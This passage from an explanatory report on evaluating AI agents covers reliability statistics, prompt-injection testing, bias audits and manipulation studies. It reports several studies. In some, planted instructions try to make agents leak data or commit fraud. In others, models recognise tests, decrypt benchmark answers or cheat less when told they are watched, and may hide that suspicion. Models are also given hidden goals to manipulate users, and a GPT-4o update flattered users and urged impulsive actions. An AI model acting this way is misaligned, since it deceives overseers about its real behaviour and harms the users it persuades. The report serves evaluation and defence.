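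The 13.8% figure needs careful interpretation because a single breach, however minor, fails a run, and software engineers reviewed the researchers' reading of the regulations. Yu and colleagues say that a failed check doesn't establish a breach of the law. But even if half the breaches were trivial or wrongly scored, a company that tested only outcomes would greatly overestimate its agent. Restrictions didn't solve the problem, because the software could block an unconfirmed dispute but couldn't make the agent give the notice.

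### Passing once and passing every time

An agent can handle the same request differently on different runs, so one test run per task isn't enough. If an agent passes a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, its chance of passing eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. A shop that receives that request eight times a day would then see at least one failure on most days.

tau-bench introduced a measure for this, *pass^k*, which is the chance that an agent passes a task *k* times out of *k*. Testers estimate it from a larger number of runs. If an agent passes 9 runs out of 10, for example, then 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so the estimate for *k* = 2 is 80%.

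An average pass rate of 90% can also hide large differences in consistency. One agent might pass each task nine times out of ten, while another always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Over eight runs per task, the first agent gets a perfect record on 43% of tasks and the second on 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is here the pass rate on one task. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1.

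The second agent is easier to manage because the shop can find out which requests it fails and send them to a clerk. But if nobody checks, it will fail the same customers every time, whereas the first agent's customers can at least try again.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability in 15 models on two benchmarks:

- *Robustness*: whether results hold up when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in another order, or a customer writes "end my plan" and not "cancel my subscription".
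- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks a constraint and how serious the result is.

Across two years of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only slightly. Models from the leading companies had similar scores. Consistency and predictability were the weakest areas, which is a problem for any escalation rule that depends on the agent's own confidence.

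The size of the gap depends partly on what the score includes. An agent loses marks for consistency if it reaches the right refund using different steps or at a different cost each time. This variation matters to an auditor but hardly to a customer. More capable models have also come out since. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly leave safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

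### How many clean runs a low failure rate takes

Some failures are so harmful that even a rate of 1% is far too high. Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent closes the wrong account less than once in 10,000 requests. As with the planted errors, the highest failure rate *q* that *n* clean runs can't rule out, with 95% confidence, is the one that gives a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05.

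Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

To support the claim that the agent fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, the shop therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. If it repairs the agent after the failure, it has to start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

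Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a wrong closure about every five days for a shop handling 2,000 requests a day. The 1-in-10,000 bound also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones and the scoring detects every failure. Having people check all 30,000 runs at $3 each would cost $90,000, so the shop would have to score runs automatically and verify a sample of the scores.

The shop can reduce the number of runs by testing the agent and its safeguards separately. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one request as the chance of a failure, times the chance that a failure gets past the controls and does harm, times the average severity of that harm. If the agent proposes a wrong closure less than once in 1,000 requests and the reviewer misses fewer than 10% of wrong closures, then fewer than one request in 10,000 ends in a wrong closure. To show both with an overall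 confidence of 95%, the shop needs about 3,700 runs of the agent without a wrong closure and 36 planted errors that the reviewer catches every time, roughly an eighth of the runs needed to test the two together. The planted errors must resemble the agent's actual mistakes, because a reviewer who catches obvious errors may miss the plausible ones that the agent tends to make.

A fixed limit in ordinary software needs far fewer tests, because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes. A programmer can read the code and try amounts just below, at and above the limit, as well as negative amounts and other currencies. For the most serious failures, it usually takes less work to make the action impossible than to prove that the agent won't attempt it.

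### Security tests and attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* rule suits accidental failures, which happen at some rate. An attacker looks for the one input that works and then reuses it, so the average failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor measure of security.

A prompt-injection test gives an agent an innocent task, such as summarising product reviews. The tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read during the task, such as a web page, and defines a harmful action that would count as a successful attack, such as sending out the customer's address. After the run, software checks whether the agent took that action. It should also check whether the agent completed the innocent task, because an agent could avoid the harmful action by refusing to read web pages, which would leave it unable to do its work.

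Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, which is easy to rerun and good for comparing two versions of an agent. But developers can train a model or adjust a filter until every attack in a known set fails, and a new attack may still succeed. In an adaptive test, the testers study the defence and revise the attacks it blocks, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The result depends on the testers' effort, so a useful report includes how much time they had, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the defence.

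Apollo Research adapted its attacks to Claude Code's automated reviewer to some extent, by searching for ones that the reviewer missed. But the 7% miss rate after Anthropic's repairs was measured on attacks that Apollo had devised before the repairs. Only another round of searching could show how well the repaired reviewer catches attacks adapted to it.

Security testers should also use a sealed copy of the systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests after agents with internet access acted against real people.

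### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned a larger prompt-injection test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex in the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have leaked sensitive data, committed fraud or stolen passwords if the test had been real. Anthropic published these results:

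| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, automated reviewer on | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, no approvals | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, automated reviewer on | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The automated reviewer clearly helped Codex, cutting successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720, or by about 70%. For Claude Code, the test can't show whether the reviewer helped, because almost no attacks succeeded without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. The zero in the first row therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks.

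The test design also limits the comparison between the companies. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model that isn't in the results, and didn't adapt them to the models in the table. The attacks might work better on later Claude models, or Anthropic might have trained those models to resist similar attacks. The testers also used their own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. This may have affected the results for OpenAI's model, which did worse on tasks that used a browser.

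If the 720 runs are independent, zero successful attacks puts the true success rate below 3/720, or about 0.4%, by the 3/*n* rule. But the runs probably aren't independent, because a model that ignores a planted instruction once will often ignore the same instruction on the same page the next nine times. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

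The correct bound probably lies in between. Statisticians who work with grouped data often divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per group and *r* is the correlation between runs in the same group. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the bound is roughly 2.3%. A count of Codex's successes in each scenario would help estimate the correlation, because its 42 successes could come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time or from 42 scenarios that each worked once.

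A tester who wants to show that successful attacks are rare should therefore run many different scenarios once each. With the same total number of runs, 720 scenarios run once each would have supported the 0.4% bound much better. Repeated runs are useful for finding out whether an attack that failed once might work on a later attempt.

Even 0.4% wouldn't be low for an agent that strangers can reach. If each of 500 different attacks had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 87%. All these bounds also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, so they don't cover an attacker who studies Fable 5 for a month.

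### Models that suspect a test

The calculations so far have assumed that an agent behaves in a test as it will with real customers. The six security agencies warned that it may not, and there is now a good deal of evidence that models consider whether they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such findings as part of a wider weakening of several properties that help people monitor AI systems.

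A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave normally. But some models do act on the belief. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, Anthropic found cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) treats this as a threat to the integrity of such tests, since the score no longer measures how well the model searches.

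In a small experiment on honesty, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the top said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and this comparison used a single, rather obvious trap.

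A test would have made the model in that experiment look better than it is, but OpenAI found tests that made models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The agents were working on long tasks and came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

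Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the evaluation. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the evaluation changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and a false one. This may also explain peralice's result, because the extra line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour.

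The shop's test score can therefore be wrong in either direction. An agent that infers it is being tested on helpfulness might pay a doubtful refund that it would refuse a real customer. If it infers that it is being tested on fraud detection, it might refuse a fair one. More runs don't correct this error. If the agent recognises the test, even 30,000 clean runs give the shop a precise estimate only of how the agent behaves in tests it recognises.

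Evaluators also find it hard to tell how often a model suspects it is being tested, because they mainly rely on its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing this suspicion. Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to examine its models' internal processing. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the awareness changed those choices. Without that information, a customer can't tell whether to trust the audit less, or by how much.

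An organisation can measure the effect on its own agent fairly easily by running the same cases with and without a line that reveals the test and its purpose, as peralice did. A large difference suggests that the results may not carry over to real use, but a small one doesn't prove that they will, since the agent may have recognised the test both times. Past requests from real customers, with the names changed, are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is the better method for organisations with enough real use to compare.

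### Releasing an agent in stages

Singapore's framework recommends a staged release, which gives the organisation evidence from real use while the possible damage is still small. The shop could begin by having the agent draft a decision on every refund request while clerks decide as usual, without seeing the drafts. This adds no risk for customers and lets the shop compare the drafts with the clerks' decisions. In the second stage, the agent would pay refunds of up to $20 for a small share of customers, and a clerk would recheck every payment the next day. Only after this stage would the shop raise the limit to $50 for everyone and check just a sample of payments. It would let the agent close accounts in the final stage, if at all.

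The 3/*n* rule can help set the length of a stage. At 100 refunds a day, the second stage needs 30 days without a serious error to put the error rate below 0.1%. If all 3,000 payments were wrong, the shop would lose $60,000. Rarer failures will probably go undetected, because one that occurs once in 10,000 refunds has about a 26% chance of appearing among 3,000.

Some failures also take a long time to notice. The customer in the first section took five months to discover that her account had been closed. A 30-day stage would have ended long before she complained, so for closures the shop should either wait much longer or contact a sample of the affected customers itself.

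Anthropic released its own automated reviewer in stages. At first, it was optional for customers and the default for Anthropic's staff. In August 2026, it became the default for individual and small-team plans. It stayed optional for longer for large companies and users of cloud services so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

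This order let businesses prepare, but the early stages may overstate the reviewer's performance. People who choose a new feature are often more experienced than those who receive it automatically, and they may give the agent clearer limits. A random sample of ordinary users would have better shown how the reviewer performs as a default.

### What to test again after a change

Test results apply to the system as it was during the test. Srivastava defines that system broadly, as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, memory, controls and setting. Each result should carry a record of the exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on. When one part changes, only the results that depend on it lapse. For the refund agent, this could work as follows:

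| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | All tests of errors, consistency and prompt injection | The payment system's limit on refunds |
| A new tool for changing addresses | Tasks where the agent could use or misuse the tool, and attacks aimed at it | The payment system's limit on refunds |
| A higher refund limit | The limit itself, escalation cases and the cost of a wrong refund | Tests of looking up orders |
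| A new returns policy | Policy and escalation cases | The check that only the customer's own records open |
| No change, but the results have expired | A sample of recent requests | Tests that haven't expired |

Like the rest of Srivastava's method, this is untested. Retesting only what has changed also requires an accurate list of dependencies, which is difficult to produce for language models. For example, a new sentence about returns could affect how an agent handles account closures. The shop should run a short version of the whole test after every change, as well as the full tests of the parts that depend on what changed.

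A new model deserves the most caution, because the same written policy had opposite effects on the two models in *SOCpilot*'s experiments. A supplier can also change a product without its customers doing anything. OpenAI released a new version of the Codex reviewer before Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, and Anthropic noted that the new version could change the figures.

The shop needs both old and new cases for retests. The old cases show whether a change has broken something that used to work. But each time developers use them to improve the agent, they become a less reliable measure of how it handles anything else. The shop should keep some cases away from the developers, as Apollo did with its secret attacks, and replace them once the developers have seen them. Real failures from each stage of the release make good replacements because they show what the original testers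 didn't think of.

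## Experiments that measure bias and manipulation of users

An agent can pass its error and security tests and still treat one group of customers worse than another, or talk people out of refunds the shop owes them. A single conversation rarely reveals either fault. Testers look for bias by comparing many similar cases, and for manipulation by studying both what the agent writes and how people respond to it.

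### Comparing outcomes across groups

The simplest bias test compares how often each group gets a favourable outcome. Suppose a model that screens job applicants invites 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women to an interview. The *impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group, so the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80, such as this one, as evidence of adverse impact.

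Small samples make the ratio unreliable. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and the model had invited ten men and seven women, the ratio would again be 0.70, but one more invitation to a woman would have raised it to 0.80. Even if a model invites every applicant with a 50% probability, one group's rate falls below four-fifths of the other's by chance in about 46% of samples with 20 people per group and about 11% of samples with 100 per group.

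Small samples can also hide real differences. If the true rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a sample of 20 from each group will show a ratio of 0.80 or better about 37% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* likewise concludes that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and often flags fair procedures.

With large samples, the rule can be too lenient. If a model invites 50% of 10,000 men and 46% of 10,000 women to interview, the ratio of 0.92 passes easily, yet 400 fewer women get an interview and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Under the Code, a small difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. An employer should therefore consider the ratio alongside the sample size and a significance test. In the first example, with 100 people per group, a gap that large would arise by chance only about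 3% of the time.

The rule may soon lose some of its official backing. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw its guidelines on unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected a final withdrawal rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. New York City separately requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

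### Changing only the name

A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. The women in the example may have had less experience, or the model may have marked them down for being women. To find out which, testers submit the same case twice, changing only a name or another marker of group membership. Economists have long tested employers this way, with pairs of fictitious applications.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They wrote pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real job postings, answering only "yes" or "no" on whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

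In most pairs, both applicants got the same answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired decisions, uses only these 1,396 pairs with different answers. If names had no systematic effect, these pairs should divide about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a division this uneven.

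Such a test needs many names, because a single name can also suggest an applicant's age or income. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Including a version with no name also shows whether a model penalises one group or rewards another. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored named candidates below the nameless version and others scored them above it. One model marked down Black, Hispanic and White candidates alike for one weak résumé.

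Swapping names can't detect every kind of bias. A model that rejects everyone with a two-year career gap treats "Anna" and "Adam" identically if their résumés match, but it will still reject more women if more women in the real applicant pool have taken time off to raise children. Only comparing groups would reveal this, so an employer needs both tests.

### Hiring experiments with conflicting results

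Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models to significantly favour White applicants. Every later model either favoured Black applicants or showed no clear gap. The pattern for gender was similar. The table gives some results in percentage points, where a positive number means the model favoured White or male applicants.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
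| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but only one model represents the stage before the overcorrection. Many of the models are small, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that offer it, so today's strongest models might behave differently.

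The averages also hide decisions that went the other way. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, at 3.01 points, and gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or about 15%. These figures imply that it accepted only the White-named applicant in about 1,460 pairs. A model with an average gap of zero could still treat thousands of people differently because of their names.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that models consistently gave higher salary estimates for men. The researchers produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Five models, including GPT-3.5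 and GPT-4o-mini, assessed every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

A smaller test with 300 résumés separated the effect of the name from that of the wording. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the pay estimate in three of four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the expert's role. Male-coded wording raised it in all four models in both roles, even though the work histories were identical. Higher estimates for assertive wording would cost many women money, because letters of recommendation tend to describe women in warmer and less assertive terms. That is true even if, as some people would argue, the wording effect isn't bias because an employer may reasonably value decisiveness.

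The two studies had consistent results for GPT-3.5 but conflicting results for newer models. In one, a DeepSeek model favoured women when it chose whom to interview. In the other, a DeepSeek model, perhaps a different version, assigned men higher salaries. Both results could be right because the tasks and the markers differ. An employer who used one model for both tasks might favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when setting salaries.

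*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models with public weights. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed in this one. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender usually brought the gap below one percentage point, but a company can't do this with a model it can use only through a supplier's service.

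At an interview rate of 50%, a 12-point gap would give an impact ratio of 0.76 and fail the four-fifths rule, while a 3-point gap would give 0.94 and pass. An employer has to test the model with its own prompt, its own job advertisements and the output it will use, because it can't rely on a bias figure measured elsewhere.

### Bias in what an agent does

A screening model gives one answer per applicant, but an agent can treat people unequally at many steps. The shop's refund agent might pay two customers the same amount but ask only one of them for photographs and make her wait a day for a supervisor. A test that compared only refund amounts would miss this difference. The shop should send identical requests under different names and compare every step, including the questions asked, the amount offered and the decision to escalate.

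Suppose the shop runs 1,000 such pairs. In 28 the agent escalates only the request with a foreign name, and in 12 only the other one, so the escalation rates differ by 1.6 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is (|28 − 12| − 1)² / (28 + 12), or about 5.6, which exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop should also run some pairs in which the name stays the same, to see how many decisions differ because the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

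The same gap can look large or trivial depending on whether the shop compares payments or refusals. If the agent pays 98% of one group's valid claims and 96% of another's, the impact ratio is 0.98. But it refuses 2% of the first group's valid claims and 4% of the second's, so customers in the second group are twice as likely to be denied money the shop owes them. Where refusals are rare and harmful, the shop should compare refusal rates too.

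*MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications. The researchers added deposits to a bank statement, changed only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits might come from abroad. When they translated invented company names into other languages, the rate at which models labelled a deposit as foreign rose by an average of 64.9 percentage points. A software framework around the agent reduced the gap for Gemini from 88 points to 60. A company name in another language is weak evidence about where money came from, and an applicant with such a deposit could face extra questions or a delay.

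Agents may also act on stereotypes about the people they work for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) collects 506 cases in which agents made different everyday choices depending on their persona. For example, 90% of agents with non-binary personas waited for an enclosed service window when an open desk was available. These agents were choosing for themselves, but a shopping or booking agent that knows its user's gender could similarly replace the user's preferences with a guess. A collection of cases can't show how common such stereotyping is.

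### Fairness measures that conflict

Bias is harder to define when groups differ in the outcome that a system predicts. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 200 people in group A and 400 in group B would default. The lender might want equal error rates, so that applicants who would repay face the same risk of refusal in both groups. It might also want the same share of refused applicants in each group to be people who would have defaulted. The table shows two models, each of which meets one of these aims. Both models refuse 80% of the people who would default.

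| | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B | Equally reliable refusals: A | Equally reliable refusals: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |
| Correct refusals | 160 of 240 (67%) | 320 of 380 (84%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
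| Applicants approved | 760 | 620 | 800 | 600 |

The first model has equal error rates for both groups, but a third of its refusals in group A are mistakes, compared with 16% in group B. The second model's refusals are equally reliable for both groups, but it is more than twice as likely to turn away good borrowers in group B as those in group A. The impact ratio is 0.82 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, so only the first passes the four-fifths rule.

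Better engineering can't remove this conflict unless the model predicts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version for systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. One condition, *calibration*, requires scores to match actual frequencies in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 default. The other conditions require both groups to have the same average score for good borrowers, *x*, and the same average score for defaulters, *y*.

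Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of defaulters. For group A, 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, or *y* = 1 − 4*x*. For group B, 600*x* + 400*y* = 400, or *y* = 1 − 1.5*x*. Both equations hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every good borrower scores 0 and every defaulter scores 1.

People who prefer equal error rates argue that a good borrower shouldn't face a higher chance of refusal because others in her group defaulted. Those who prefer calibration reply that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, or the lender will refuse people in one group at a lower risk of default than in the other. Others favour similar approval rates because the records may be biased. For example, if investigators checked one group more often, the data will show more fraud in that group even if the true rates are equal.

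Some remedies also fail the name-swap test. A lender that uses a different cut-off score for each group to equalise errors will sometimes change its decision when only the applicant's group changes.

The choice of main measure should depend on which mistake does the most harm. When a system refuses loans or benefits, the people it wrongly refuses suffer most of the harm, so the rate of wrongful refusals should take priority. The organisation should choose this measure before it sees the results and publish the others alongside it, so that it cannot pick the measure on which its system looks best.

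### How manipulation differs from persuasion

The refund agent can treat every group alike and still influence all of them unfairly. Suppose a customer wants her money back and the agent tries to persuade her to accept an exchange. It can fairly tell her that a replacement would arrive tomorrow while a refund takes five days, if that is true, because she can weigh this information. But inventing a deadline or making her feel guilty about hurting a small business would bypass her judgment.

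*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's right to decide.

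A test has to measure both the methods an agent uses to influence people and the effect on those people. Counting only manipulative phrases doesn't show whether anyone acted on them, and measuring only whether people changed their minds makes an agent that gives excellent advice look as dangerous as one that lies. Measuring both also shows which methods work, and these may not be the ones that look worst.

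### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two fictitious investment funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. A third of the participants then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative methods. In the other, they gave it the goal but no methods, and told it not to deceive anyone.

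Afterwards, participants stated their view again and could act on it, for instance by donating part of their bonus. The table shows how many people switched sides among those who initially disagreed with the position supported by the cards or the model.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
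| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers also used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative methods, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. At least one of these methods appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. On public policy, the two versions of the AI didn't differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while blaming another group and casting doubt on people or institutions around the participant were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting.

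The effect on actions was smaller. In the finance study, 62% of people who talked with the manipulative version put some of their bonus into the investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. On public policy, the difference in donations could have been due to chance.

Unlike the cards, a conversation lets people ask questions, so participants may have changed their investments because they understood the funds better rather than because they were manipulated. A third AI version that gave balanced information would have helped to separate these two effects. The cards also differed between topics, which may partly explain the weak result for health, where participants read what looked like user reviews. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. A company therefore can't assume that a test on one topic or in one country covers the rest.

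### Facts as a means of persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is a larger study that measured which features make a model persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

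Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and moral appeals. A plain instruction to be persuasive moved them by 8.3 points.

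The researchers checked 466,769 claims with the help of another model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and found that 81% were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for facts. The researchers estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

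Models may make false claims as a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive. Either way, a test that looks only for fear, guilt and false urgency could miss an agent that calmly makes twenty claims, six of them false, so manipulation tests should also check the accuracy of an agent's claims.

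These participants were paid volunteers who talked with the models for nine minutes on average. Many people wouldn't discuss housing policy with a chatbot for that long in their own time. The study measured opinions, not votes or purchases, and its models date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer systems are probably at least as persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do.

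### Automated tests of manipulative design

Few companies can recruit thousands of people to test every new version of an agent. Automated tests are much cheaper. *DarkBench* (2025) checks language models' replies for manipulative design patterns, including flattery, tactics to keep the user talking, and "sneaking" (slipping in changes without the user's agreement). Its creators acknowledge that their choice of patterns and prompts may reflect their biases.

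The shop could write a similar test for its own agent. A simulated customer asks for a refund she is entitled to, refuses the first offer of an exchange and asks again. Software then checks whether the agent invented a deadline, left out the cash refund option or kept pressing her after she refused.

But simulated customers don't behave like real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the share of replies that used manipulative methods rose from 8.8% to 22.3% when the model had no instruction to manipulate, and from 30.3% to 64.5% when it had one. Automated tests are therefore better for comparing two versions of an agent than for estimating how often customers will meet manipulation. To measure the effect on people, which automated tests can't do, the shop could give a few hundred volunteers the same valid claim and send half to the agent and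 half to a plain web form. If 90% of those using the form get their money but only 70% of those using the agent do, the agent is preventing some people from getting refunds, even if its replies don't look manipulative.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

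The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery, although the company's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

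The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and people often like flattery. The same ratings may have helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added them as a training signal, and it initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

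OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch. It promised to act on testers' doubts even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to act on doubts is the most valuable of these, because a test for flattery would miss other problems. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not say how much doubt would require action.

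A shop that chooses between two versions of its refund agent by customer ratings may pick a charming one that talks people out of refunds over a blunt one that pays them. The shop should also compare how many customers with valid claims received refunds from each version.

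## What usage data and compliance records show

Records of ordinary use show what people do with the controls outside experiments. The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's programming agent, and the largest set of compliance records comes from US federal agencies.

### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in its earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

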